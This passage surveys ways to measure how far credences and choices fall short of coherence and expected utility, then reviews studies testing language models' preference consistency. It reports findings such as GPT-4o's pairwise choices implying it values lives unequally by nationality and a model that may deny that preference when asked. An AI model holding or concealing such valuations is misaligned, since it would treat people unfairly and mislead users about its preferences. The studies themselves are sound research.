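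Alternatively, we can measure how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones. These are 0.5 and 0.5 if we use straight-line distance. If we instead add up the changes to each credence, 0.6 and 0.4 are just as near, because lowering one credence by 0.2 counts the same as lowering both by 0.1.

The betting measure also requires us to choose how to account for the size of the bets. A trader who sold Maya tickets worth $1,000 each would win $200 from her, although her beliefs would be the same. We could allow only tickets worth $1, in which case Maya loses 20 cents, or divide her loss by the total value of the tickets, which gives 10 cents per dollar.

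These choices affect who counts as more coherent when there are several claims, but not when there is only one claim and its negation. Suppose Nora and Omar each have credences in four unrelated claims and their negations. Nora has credence 0.65 in one claim and 0.65 in its negation, which add up to 1.3, and her other three pairs are coherent. Omar has credence 0.55 in all eight, so each of his four pairs adds up to 1.1.

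| Measure | Nora | Omar | More coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change needed | 0.3 | 0.4 | Nora |
| Largest change to any one credence | 0.15 | 0.05 | Omar |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.045 | 0.02 | Omar |
| Sure loss with $1 tickets | $0.30 | $0.40 | Nora |
| Sure loss per dollar of tickets | $0.15 | $0.05 | Omar |

(For the second and third rows, we spread each pair's change evenly over its two credences, which makes the figures as small as possible.)

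The bets don't help us choose between the distances, because each way of limiting the bets produces a loss equal to a different distance. If the trader can sell one $1 ticket on every claim, he profits from all of Omar's small errors, and Omar's loss equals the total change. If we divide the loss by the value of the tickets, the trader does best against Nora by selling her only the two tickets on her bad pair, and the result equals the largest change.

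In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares betting measures, distance measures and a measure based on coherent subsets of a person's credences. She argues that one particular betting measure and a corresponding distance measure are especially well suited to capturing overall incoherence. But a measure that captures overall incoherence well may not be the right one for every purpose, so we still need to know why we care about incoherence.

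### Choosing a measure by what coherence is good for

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses a method from Staffel's later book *Unsettled Thoughts*. We first find a value that explains why rationality requires coherence, and a way in which people can have more or less of it. We then choose a measure of distance on which getting closer to coherence brings more of that value.

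One candidate is accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains, Maya's score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is the same if it stays dry. If she lowers both credences to 0.55, her score falls to 0.505 and her sure loss falls from 20 cents to 10. If she lowers both to 0.5, her score falls to 0.5 and she no longer has a sure loss. These changes make her more accurate and less exploitable, and she can know this without knowing whether it will rain.

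Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved that a person with any incoherent credences can move towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed to improve her accuracy and also reduces her sure betting loss. This gives people who will never be fully coherent a reason to become more coherent.

The proof restricts how we can measure accuracy. Most importantly, the measure must be strictly proper, which means that a coherent person always expects her own credences to do better than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute difference between credence and truth is not, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with credence 0.8 in rain would expect an average error of 0.32 (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) from keeping that credence, but only 0.2 from pretending to be certain of rain.

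If we accept the Brier score, the corresponding measure of distance is the sum of squared changes in credence. Maya's squared distance from 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is exactly how much her score improves when she moves there. Likewise, for every additive, continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy, the corresponding distance equals the largest improvement in accuracy that a person could be certain of getting by changing her credences.

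A more coherent person can still be worse off than a less coherent one. Suppose Priya has credence 0.9 that her team will win and 0.5 that it won't, while Tom has credence 0.4 that it will win and 0.7 that it won't. Tom is much more coherent, since his squared distance from the nearest coherent credences is 0.005 and Priya's is 0.08. But if the team wins, Priya is far more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.26 against Tom's 0.85. De Bona and Staffel's result doesn't apply to this comparison, because Tom's credences aren't on the direct path from Priya's to the nearest coherent ones.

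To say that Tom is still doing better in some way, we need the further principle that it is better to pass up a small guaranteed improvement than a large one. This is plausible, because someone who turns down a free $90 seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a free $1, even if the first person ends up richer for other reasons. But someone who cares only about accuracy could reject the principle, since applying it means judging Priya by the alternatives she passed up rather than by her accuracy.

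Valuing accuracy does not determine a single measure either. Another strictly proper measure, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who has credence 0 in something true. Suppose one person has credence 0 in rain and 0 in no rain, while another has credence 0.7 in each of ten unrelated claims and 0.7 in each of their negations. By squared distance, the first person is closer to coherence (0.5 against 0.8). By the distance that goes with the logarithmic score, the second person is closer, because the first is infinitely far from coherence.

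Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, go further and deny that the standard scoring rules capture what we value in beliefs. They argue that the history of science is full of counterexamples. If they are right, then even people who agree that coherence serves what we value in beliefs may not have a way to measure it.

### Becoming coherent in the wrong direction

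Konek accepts accuracy as a value but argues that sure betting loss is a poor measure of how useful a person's credences are. He uses an example from earlier work by Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson and James Joyce, in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua's credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2.

The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. If Joshua adopts them, he can no longer lose money to a Dutch book, but he discards what he knows about heads. The obvious repair is instead to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

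Suppose he has to choose between a cautious option and a bold one:

| Option | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Expected utility given the real chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Bold | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses the bold option. If he raises that credence to 0.5, he values the cautious option at 3.5 and the bold one at 2.5, so he chooses the cautious option and forgoes 0.8 units of expected utility. If he relies instead on his credence in tails, he treats heads as 0.8 likely and chooses wrongly. To correct this choice, he would have to raise his credence in tails above two-thirds, but the nearest coherent credences raise it only to 0.5.

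The betting measure gives the same result for the good repair and the bad one. Halfway through the bad repair, which ends at 0.5 and 0.5, Joshua's credences are 0.35 and 0.35. Halfway through the good repair, which ends at 0.2 and 0.8, they are 0.2 and 0.5. His sure loss is 15 cents per dollar in both cases, but given the coin's real chances, his expected Brier score is 0.545 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, where lower is better.

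A slightly incoherent person can even have more useful credences than a coherent one. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails expose a person to a sure loss, while credences of 0.5 in each do not. Yet in every choice between two options whose payoffs depend on this coin, the incoherent credences lead to at least as much expected utility, and sometimes more. Konek also points out that conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters can both be perfectly coherent.

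Joshua's case shows that a coherence score leaves out a lot of what makes an agent choose well. It isn't a counterexample to Staffel's advice, because she doesn't claim that people should always move to the nearest coherent credences.

Konek keeps Staffel's method but replaces the betting measure with what he calls guidance value. For each possible choice between two options, he calculates how much utility the option recommended by a credence loses compared with the best option, given whether the claim is true. He then takes a weighted average of these losses over all such choices. He proves that, under weak assumptions about the weights, any such measure is strictly proper. So for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are guaranteed to guide action better.

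Accuracy and guidance may each have their own scoring rule. Konek shows that a person can improve on both at once if the two rules are similar enough, but otherwise she may have to choose between them. For example, suppose someone has credence 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, and we measure accuracy with the spherical score and guidance with the logarithmic score. Any small change towards coherence that guarantees an improvement in accuracy then fails to guarantee one in guidance, and vice versa. Konek admits that he has no real argument that the two rules must be similar, and he proves his result only for a single claim and its negation.

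### A ranking that depends on a coin toss

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic raises a different worry, that new evidence can change which of two people is closer to coherence. He imagines two people, whom we can call Lena and Max, who don't know a coin's chance t of landing tails. Each has a curve that shows how much credence they give to every possible value of t between 0 and 1. The area under the curve should be 1.

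Lena's curve is 1 ÷ (1 − t), which rises so steeply as t approaches 1 that the area under it is infinite. Max's curve is 1 ÷ √(t(1 − t)), and the area under it is about 3.14. Lena and Max are both incoherent, but Max is clearly closer to coherence.

They then toss the coin once and use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities on the result. If the coin lands tails, they multiply the height of the curve at each point by t, and if it lands heads, they multiply it by 1 − t. The usual next step is to rescale the curve so that its area is 1, but Babic leaves this out because it would remove the incoherence we are trying to measure.

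| | Lena's total | Max's total | Closer to coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | 3.14 | Max |
| After tails | Infinite | 1.57 | Max |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 | Lena |

Neither person becomes less coherent. Max gets closer to coherence whichever way the coin lands, but if it lands heads, Lena becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes him. Babic finds this unacceptable. Max and Lena learned from the evidence in the same way and neither controlled the coin, so he thinks the result shouldn't change our view of who is more rational. The same reversal can happen after any finite number of tosses if they all land heads, although this becomes less likely as the number grows.

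Babic's example depends on how people with incoherent credences should update them. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard updating rule isn't defined for people who start out incoherent. They extend a betting argument for that rule to work out what a good updating plan must look like, whether or not someone starts out coherent. If incoherent people should not use Babic's unscaled version of Bayes' rule, his example doesn't show that diligent learners can swap places by luck.

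If the ranking can change by luck, that seems to be a problem mainly for people who judge someone's rationality by how close their credences are to coherence. If we only want to know whether Lena's or Max's credences are closer to coherence now, we have no reason to expect the answer to stay the same after they learn something. But Babic's example gives us a reason not to treat a single score as a measure of a lasting trait. To say that a trained system tends to have coherent credences, we would have to measure its credences after it had received many different pieces of evidence.

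### Whose interests count?

Staffel's method makes closeness to coherence depend on a value, so closeness may seem interest-relative. Konek's weights are a good test of this because he considers three possible sources for them.

The weights might be the objective chances that the person will face each kind of choice, her own credences about which choices she will face, or how much she cares about choosing well in each kind. None of these is about the assessor's interests.

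The weights can matter a great deal. Suppose a road has a 0.45 chance of being blocked, and one delivery robot has credence 0.3 that it is blocked while another has credence 0.6. A robot should take a detour if the probability of a blockage is above a threshold that depends on the length of the detour and the urgency of the parcel. When the threshold is 0.4, the detour is the better choice and only the second robot takes it. When the threshold is 0.5, the direct road is better and only the first robot takes it. The deliveries the robots actually have to make can therefore determine which credence is more useful, whatever an observer cares about.

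If the weights are objective chances, the measure, like average loss, is independent of the observer but not intrinsic in the stricter sense. If they are the agent's own credences, the measure might be intrinsic even in the stricter sense. But an incoherent agent may also have incoherent credences about which choices it will face, and then the weights may not be well defined.

Konek rejects the third option, on which the weights reflect what the agent cares about. If Joshua cares most about choices he will almost certainly never face, preferring credences that do well in those choices would be wishful thinking. This seems right, at least if utilities already reflect how much is at stake. An urgent parcel should matter more because the robot loses more utility when it is late, and also giving it more weight would count its urgency twice.

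An observer can still choose a measure that reflects her own interests. A safety engineer might give most of the weight to rare situations in which a mistake would be catastrophic for people, even if the agent is unlikely to face those situations and has no preference about the outcome. Her measure is legitimate, but it is relative to her interests. So choosing a measure by the value it serves does not settle the dispute, because the value can be the agent's or the observer's, and someone also has to decide whether to assess accuracy or guidance.

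### What Afriat's index misses

The most widely used measure of consistency in choices is the Afriat index, which Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2 on Monday, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $8, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. The index is the fraction to which we must shrink her budgets to remove this contradiction. Here we must shrink them from $10 to $8, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

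Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, point out that this index tests only whether someone maximises some utility function, which need not be an expected utility. Suppose Ines buys points in two accounts, and a fair coin toss then decides which of the accounts pays out. She makes two choices:

| | Price of a point in account 1 | Price of a point in account 2 | Points she buys in account 1 | Points she buys in account 2 | Total cost |
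|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Second choice | 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 55 |

Ines's Afriat index is 1 because these choices don't contradict each other. When she made the first choice, she could have afforded the combination she bought in the second, which would have cost 70, but when she made the second, she couldn't have afforded the combination from the first, which would have cost 60.

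Yet she can't be a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser. For a risk-averse person, each further point adds no more utility than the last. With even odds, a maximiser divides her money so that the extra utility from one more point in each account is proportional to that point's price. In the first choice, an extra point must therefore be worth 3 times as much to Ines when she has 20 points as when she has 30. In the second, it must be worth 1.5 times as much at 10 points as at 40. But the value of an extra point can't fall by a factor of 3 between 20 and 30 points and only 1.5 over the wider range from 10 to 40.

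Shrinking her budgets can't fix this, because the problem is how she responds to the price ratio, which stays the same.

### How far the theory has to bend

Echenique and colleagues instead measure how much we have to bend expected utility theory to make it fit. They let a person's beliefs change from one choice to the next, but limit how far they can stray from the real probabilities. A person's choices are within e of expected utility if a single risk-averse utility function fits them all and, for any two outcomes of the gamble, her odds always satisfy

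1 ÷ (1 + e) ≤ believed odds ÷ true odds ≤ 1 + e

Her score is the smallest e that fits her choices. An exact, risk-averse maximiser scores 0, and a large enough e will fit any choices.

Ines's score is about 0.41. Her choices make sense if she acts as though account 2 had a 41% probability of paying out in the first choice and 59% in the second, and no smaller distortion would make sense of them.

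Instead of adjusting her beliefs, we could suppose that she misperceives the prices, for example that in both choices she acts as though a point in account 1 costs about 2.12 times as much as a point in account 2. We could also suppose that her utility from each account varies randomly. Echenique and colleagues prove that all three methods give the same score. An observer who thinks Ines has strange beliefs and one who thinks she misreads prices will therefore agree on how far she is from expected utility.

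They also prove that a test finds the score without searching through utility functions. We divide each price by the probability that the account pays out to get an adjusted price. We then list any pairs of payoffs in which the first is larger than the second, as long as each choice supplies as many of the larger payoffs as of the smaller ones. For each pair, we divide the adjusted price of the larger payoff by that of the smaller one. Finally, we multiply these ratios together.

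For an exact maximiser, the product never exceeds 1, because she buys less where points cost more. For someone with a score of e, it never exceeds (1 + e)ᵐ, where m is the number of larger payoffs left after cancelling any that also appear as smaller ones. Conversely, if every list passes this test for some e, a utility function exists that fits the choices within e.

For Ines, we can pair the 20 points from her first choice with the 10 from her second, and the 40 from her second with the 30 from her first. The adjusted prices are 6 and 3 in the first pair and 2 and 2 in the second. The product is (6 ÷ 3) × (2 ÷ 2) = 2, and nothing cancels, so m is 2. Her score e must therefore satisfy (1 + e)² ≥ 2, so it is at least 0.41.

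### Three experiments on people

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to data from three large online experiments that other economists had run, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States. Each person made 25 choices much like Ines's. A line on the screen showed the available combinations of points in two accounts. The person clicked on one combination and had an even chance of receiving the points from either account.

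| Experiment | People | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2014 | 1,182 | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| United States, 2016 | 1,119 | 2.49 | 2.53 |
| United States, 2019 | 1,423 | 2.49 | 2.09 |

Only 5 of the 3,724 people were exactly consistent with risk-averse expected utility, and Echenique and colleagues left them out of the averages. A score of 2.53 is large. To explain the choices of someone with that score, we have to suppose that she treated an even chance as about a 78% chance at least once.

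Many of the same people had a perfect Afriat index, so their choices fit some utility function, but their scores for expected utility (e) varied about as much as everyone else's. Across the three experiments, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.35. It is negative because a high Afriat index and a low e both indicate consistency. So we can infer rather little about how close someone is to maximising expected utility from knowing that she is close to maximising some utility function.

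The gap is partly explained by a common mistake: some people put more points in the more expensive account, although both accounts were equally likely to pay out. They could have swapped the amounts, faced the same gamble, and had money left over. A person can do this and still have a perfect Afriat index, because she might prefer account 2, but no expected-utility maximiser who knows the odds and wants more points would do it.

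Measures designed for expected utility also give conflicting results. Matthew Polisson and colleagues adapted Afriat's method of shrinking budgets to test expected utility directly. Their index and e are strongly correlated, but many people do well on one and badly on the other. One person in the 2016 experiment divided her points almost equally every time. She had a perfect score on the adapted index but a large e.

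A simplified case shows how this disagreement can arise. Suppose a point in account 2 costs 3 times as much as a point in account 1. One person buys 49 points in account 1 and 51 in account 2, while another buys 10 and 90. Both made the mistake of buying more of the expensive points. For both, e is 2, because to explain their choices they would have to believe that account 2 was 3 times as likely to pay out. But by swapping the amounts, the first person would have saved about 2% of her budget and the second about 57%. It therefore makes sense to treat these two people alike when asking what beliefs would explain their choices, but not when asking how much they wasted.

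Because e is set by the choices that are hardest to fit, Echenique and colleagues also checked whether a few bad choices drove their results. They recalculated the scores without each person's worst one or two choices, and again using the average distortion instead of the largest. The general pattern stayed the same, including the correlations with the Afriat index and with facts about the participants. For example, younger people and those who did better on reasoning tests tended to be closer to maximising expected utility. This fits the idea that more capable agents come closer to the ideal, though it is a correlation among people.

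### How large is too large?

We can't tell from a score whether someone is close enough to count as approximately an expected-utility maximiser. Echenique and colleagues therefore designed a statistical test of whether a person could be an expected-utility maximiser who sometimes misperceives prices. The test rejects expected utility for fewer people if we allow more misperception. Under the assumptions that allow the least, it rejected expected utility for at most 30% of people in the Dutch experiment and at most 11% and 21% in the American ones.

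The data are consistent with almost nobody in these experiments having maximised expected utility, but also with most of them having done so with some errors in reading the prices. Failing to reject a hypothesis is weak evidence for it, especially when the test allows for large errors. The measure also assumes risk aversion, so someone who maximised expected utility exactly but wasn't risk-averse could still get a high score.

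The scores also depend on which budgets the experimenters offered. A person's e can't be larger than the largest ratio between adjusted prices, minus 1. If no point in an experiment cost more than 1.5 times as much as any other, and both accounts were equally likely to pay out, nobody could score above 0.5, whatever they chose. In the 2016 experiment, where everyone faced the same 25 budgets, 172 people had the same score of 3.5925. For all of them, the choice that required the largest adjustment was on the same budget, where points in account 1 cost about 4.6 times as much as points in account 2. Without that budget, their scores might have been lower. For this reason, Echenique and colleagues warn against comparing scores between experiments.

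These data therefore show how close people came to maximising expected utility on a menu of budgets that an experimenter chose. Anyone who gave the same task to a language model would also have to choose a menu. The menu needn't reflect the experimenter's interests, since she could copy the prices and risks that the agent encounters in ordinary use, much as Konek's weights can come from the choices a person is likely to face. The agent's environment would then determine the menu, though the score might not hold in a new environment.

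## Tests of preference consistency in language models

People in the budget experiments chose between points that they had a real chance of receiving. Researchers can't easily pay a language model, so they usually describe two outcomes and ask which it prefers. They then look for a utility function that fits the answers. In studies from 2025 and 2026, a utility function fitted models' answers to these questions very well, but the fit was much less good when researchers asked in other ways.

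### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them, favouring pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. Because models don't always give the same answer, the researchers asked each model about each pair 20 times, 10 in each order, for a total of about 179,000 answers per model.

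They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It treats each comparison as if the language model drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher one:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a coffee mug has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The language model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the 1,000 averages and variances that best match the observed proportions.

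Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs of outcomes they had held out. A prediction was correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. Accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The utilities tended to fit better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (the correlation was 0.76). Preference cycles also became rarer as scores rose. Deciding the three comparisons among three outcomes by coin toss produces a cycle a quarter of the time, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models.

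A model can fit the Thurstonian formula perfectly without being an exact maximiser. In the kayak example, the model fits perfectly but picks the worse outcome 16% of the time. The accuracy score also does not distinguish a model that chooses the kayak 55% of the time from one that always chooses it.

The test of completeness is less convincing. Larger models chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as emerging completeness. But a complete ranking can contain ties, so completeness doesn't require decisiveness. The forced choice also hides the preferential gaps that Thornley described, since a model with a gap still has to answer "A" or "B".

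An expected-utility maximiser must also value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared them with this average. The mean gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). They found a similar trend when the prompt left the model to work out the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the expected utility of the individual candidates winning.

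More capable models didn't come closer to the textbook ideal in every respect. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and found that the choices of more capable models fitted a hyperbolic discount curve more closely. Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its plans. For example, an agent might divide the value of a payment by 1 + 0.5 × the delay in months. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,400 in a month, because the later payment is worth only $933 to it. But it would prefer $1,400 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months ($187 against $143), so if it applies the same rule a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. The models chose only between money now and money later, so the experiment doesn't show that they would reverse their plans.

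A fitted utility can also depend on what a model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. Two models with the same goals could therefore have different fitted utilities.

### Asking in another way

Mazeika and colleagues then asked the models open-ended questions, such as which single painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 36.6% of the time.

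If a question has ten possible answers, random guessing picks the best one only 10% of the time, so 60% is substantial agreement. However, the score doesn't reflect the size of the errors. A model that always named its second favourite painting would score zero, even if it was almost indifferent between its top two.

In an online discussion of the paper, critics objected that this experiment only checks whether two ways of asking about preferences agree. People often state one preference and act on another, and the worry about an AI maximising utility is about what it does. One critic wanted to see a model behave consistently with one utility function in very different settings where its actions had at least slightly real consequences. A defender replied that we can only make a language model act by asking it what to do, and doubted that most creatures would name their best option 60% of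 the time without stopping to think.

The defender is right that there is no sharp line between answering and acting, since a language model that controls a robot does so by producing text. But the critics are asking for a harder test, because a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, and its answer doesn't compete with any other goal. One participant in the discussion said that whether the paper had shown utility maximisation depended on the definition, and that the evidence was sufficient if a utility maximiser is anything that answers consistently when asked in different ways.

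Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's pairwise choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note, however, that the model may deny this preference if asked outright.

### Testing whether preferences act as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a test closer to what the critics wanted. The researchers first fitted utilities for seven models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus), with a separate ranking for each of four kinds of outcome. Three kinds involved saving lives and varied the number saved along with the religion, nationality or animal species of those saved (60 giant pandas, for instance). The fourth was political policies.

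The 28 rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, with accuracy ranging from 88.9% to 100%. By this test, all seven models look a lot like agents with a utility function.

The researchers then had the models write persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered, and saw each pair in both orders. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 in total.

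If the fitted utilities acted as incentives, the models should have written better for the outcomes they ranked highly. The judges preferred those texts 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first won | 95% interval |
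|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

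An expected-utility maximiser would make an extra effort only if the expected gain exceeded the disutility of the effort. Suppose extra effort raises a model's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4 and has a disutility of 0.3 units. If a high-ranked outcome is worth 5 units more to the model than no funding, the expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units. If a low-ranked outcome is worth only 1 unit more, the expected gain is 0.1 units. A maximiser would therefore work harder only for the high-ranked outcome.

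The models apparently could have written better texts for high-ranked outcomes than they did. In the last row of the table, those texts were no better than texts written for the ordinary prompt, whereas an appeal for effort easily improved on that prompt. This counts against the explanation that the judges saw no difference because the models were maximisers with no reason to hold back effort, and so tried their hardest for both outcomes.

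The researchers checked some other explanations. Pairs with larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. On the essay task, the researchers also let the models reason first, and this made no difference either.

Perhaps the models didn't believe the sponsor's offer, so even a perfect maximiser would have had no reason to try harder. This is less likely given that the models wrote worse when winning would fund a harmful cause. But the researchers chose those causes because training had probably taught the models to avoid them. The models might therefore have been reluctant to help with anything harmful, whether or not they took the offer seriously.

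The result also doesn't rule out a small effect, since the interval extends to 53.6%. The researchers didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that preferences might guide behaviour in other settings. They cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So the fitted utilities may predict some kinds of behaviour and not others.

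### Testing the axioms directly

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, measured how often language models' decisions satisfied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, using questions designed to test them. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they generated reasoning before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. The researchers fit utilities only to reasoning models.

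Mazeika and colleagues found highly consistent preferences in models that had to answer with a single letter. The two studies used different questions and models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but their results suggest quite different things about what a model can do without reasoning.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also required single-letter answers. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. One option might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

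A language model scores every possible next word or symbol, and those with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. At the standard setting, the odds of answering "A" over "B" are e raised to the difference between their scores. Buchanan and Foster treat this difference as the strength of the model's preference. They read the scores directly from models with public weights and estimated the difference for commercial models from repeated choices.

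The models did well on three of the six tests. They almost always rejected investments with lower returns and more risk, ranked investments transitively, and responded smoothly to small changes in the figures. They did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant features affected their choices. Changing an investment's position on the menu could change how strongly a model preferred it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others.

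These effects rarely change a model's ranking. Suppose a model's score for investment A is 2 higher than for B, so it picks A 88% of the time. If moving A down the menu lowers its score by 0.5, the model still picks A 82% of the time. But if A starts only 0.3 ahead, the same move reduces its share from 57% to 45%, and the model now picks B more often. An observer will therefore usually get a stable answer about which investment the model prefers, but may not get one about how strongly it prefers it.

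Researchers also disagree about how to test a single axiom, such as completeness. Buchanan and Foster measure it by how likely the model is to answer with a label from the menu. A program that answered "A" or "B" at random would get a perfect score on this measure, but the lowest possible score on decisiveness, which Mazeika and colleagues use as a sign of completeness.

### Prices that don't match

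Some AI assistants estimate how much a user would pay for items and choose on the user's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates fit a single utility function. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels.

Ford and colleagues asked two kinds of question. One asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other described two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. They assumed that the value of an offer is the item's value in dollars minus its price, but allowed each item to have any value.

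Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another. The flights are listed at $250 and $300, so the user would gain $50 from the first and $80 from the second. The second flight could therefore cost $30 more before the user became indifferent between them. If the model instead answers that the second flight would have to cost $10 less for the user to be indifferent, its two answers differ by $40 and imply that different flights are the better deal.

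Ford and colleagues measure inconsistency by finding the values that best fit all the answers. In this example, those values are about $313 and $367, which miss each of the three answers by about $13. Averaging many answers to each question removes random variation, but it can't remove an inconsistency between the averages.

Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question, that persisted across repeated answers. They conclude that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise the models' judgements.

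Checking whether the sizes of a model's preferences add up is a stricter test than looking for cycles. A model might value B at $10 more than A, C at $10 more than B, and C at $50 more than A. It ranks the three items consistently, but the first two differences add up to $20, not $50. This matters for expected utility because choosing between risky options depends on the size of preferences as well as their order.

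The models were judging what someone else wants, so a model could fail this test and still have consistent preferences of its own. The assumption about money might also be wrong for large purchases that leave the user with much less to spend on other things.

### When the wording matters

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the utilities they measured don't depend much on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions.

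Their procedure averages over the order of the options. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome in 10 of the 20 trials, so it would look indifferent. Averaging keeps a preference for the first option out of the fitted utilities, but a user who asks the question once would still encounter it.

Emotional wording can have much larger effects. Tak and colleagues studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, which normally took a gamble when the expected payoff was higher than the sure amount. For example, it would prefer a 10% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $5. When the prompt told it to simulate fear, it almost never gambled at any payoff tested. Inducing fear by directly altering the model's internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects.

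Emotional prompts reduced the model's compliance with the axioms only modestly. Under the fear prompt, the model was still fairly consistent, but it had a different attitude to risk. So we may be able to describe the model as roughly an expected-utility maximiser under each prompt, but with a different utility function for each.

### One preference ordering or several?

How closely a model approximates an expected-utility maximiser can depend on the test. GPT-5.4 mini's rankings predicted 94.3% of its held-out choices on average, but were almost useless for predicting when it would write well.

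This might seem to show that how closely a model approximates an expected-utility maximiser depends on the evaluator's interests. Someone who wants to predict its survey answers can treat it as a maximiser. An employer who wants to know whether it will do worse work for a cause it ranks low would gain nothing by treating it as a maximiser of the utilities inferred from those answers. Each chooses the test that suits their purpose, and neither seems mistaken.

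Alternatively, these models may have no single stable preference ordering. If we need different utility functions for a model's prices and its comparisons, or for when it is calm and when it simulates fear, then it isn't close to being a maximiser, which has only one. It only looks close because each test covers a small part of its behaviour. In the study by Ford and colleagues, any set of answers about single items would have been consistent, because we can always assign each item the value the model gave. We can test consistency only by adding comparisons.

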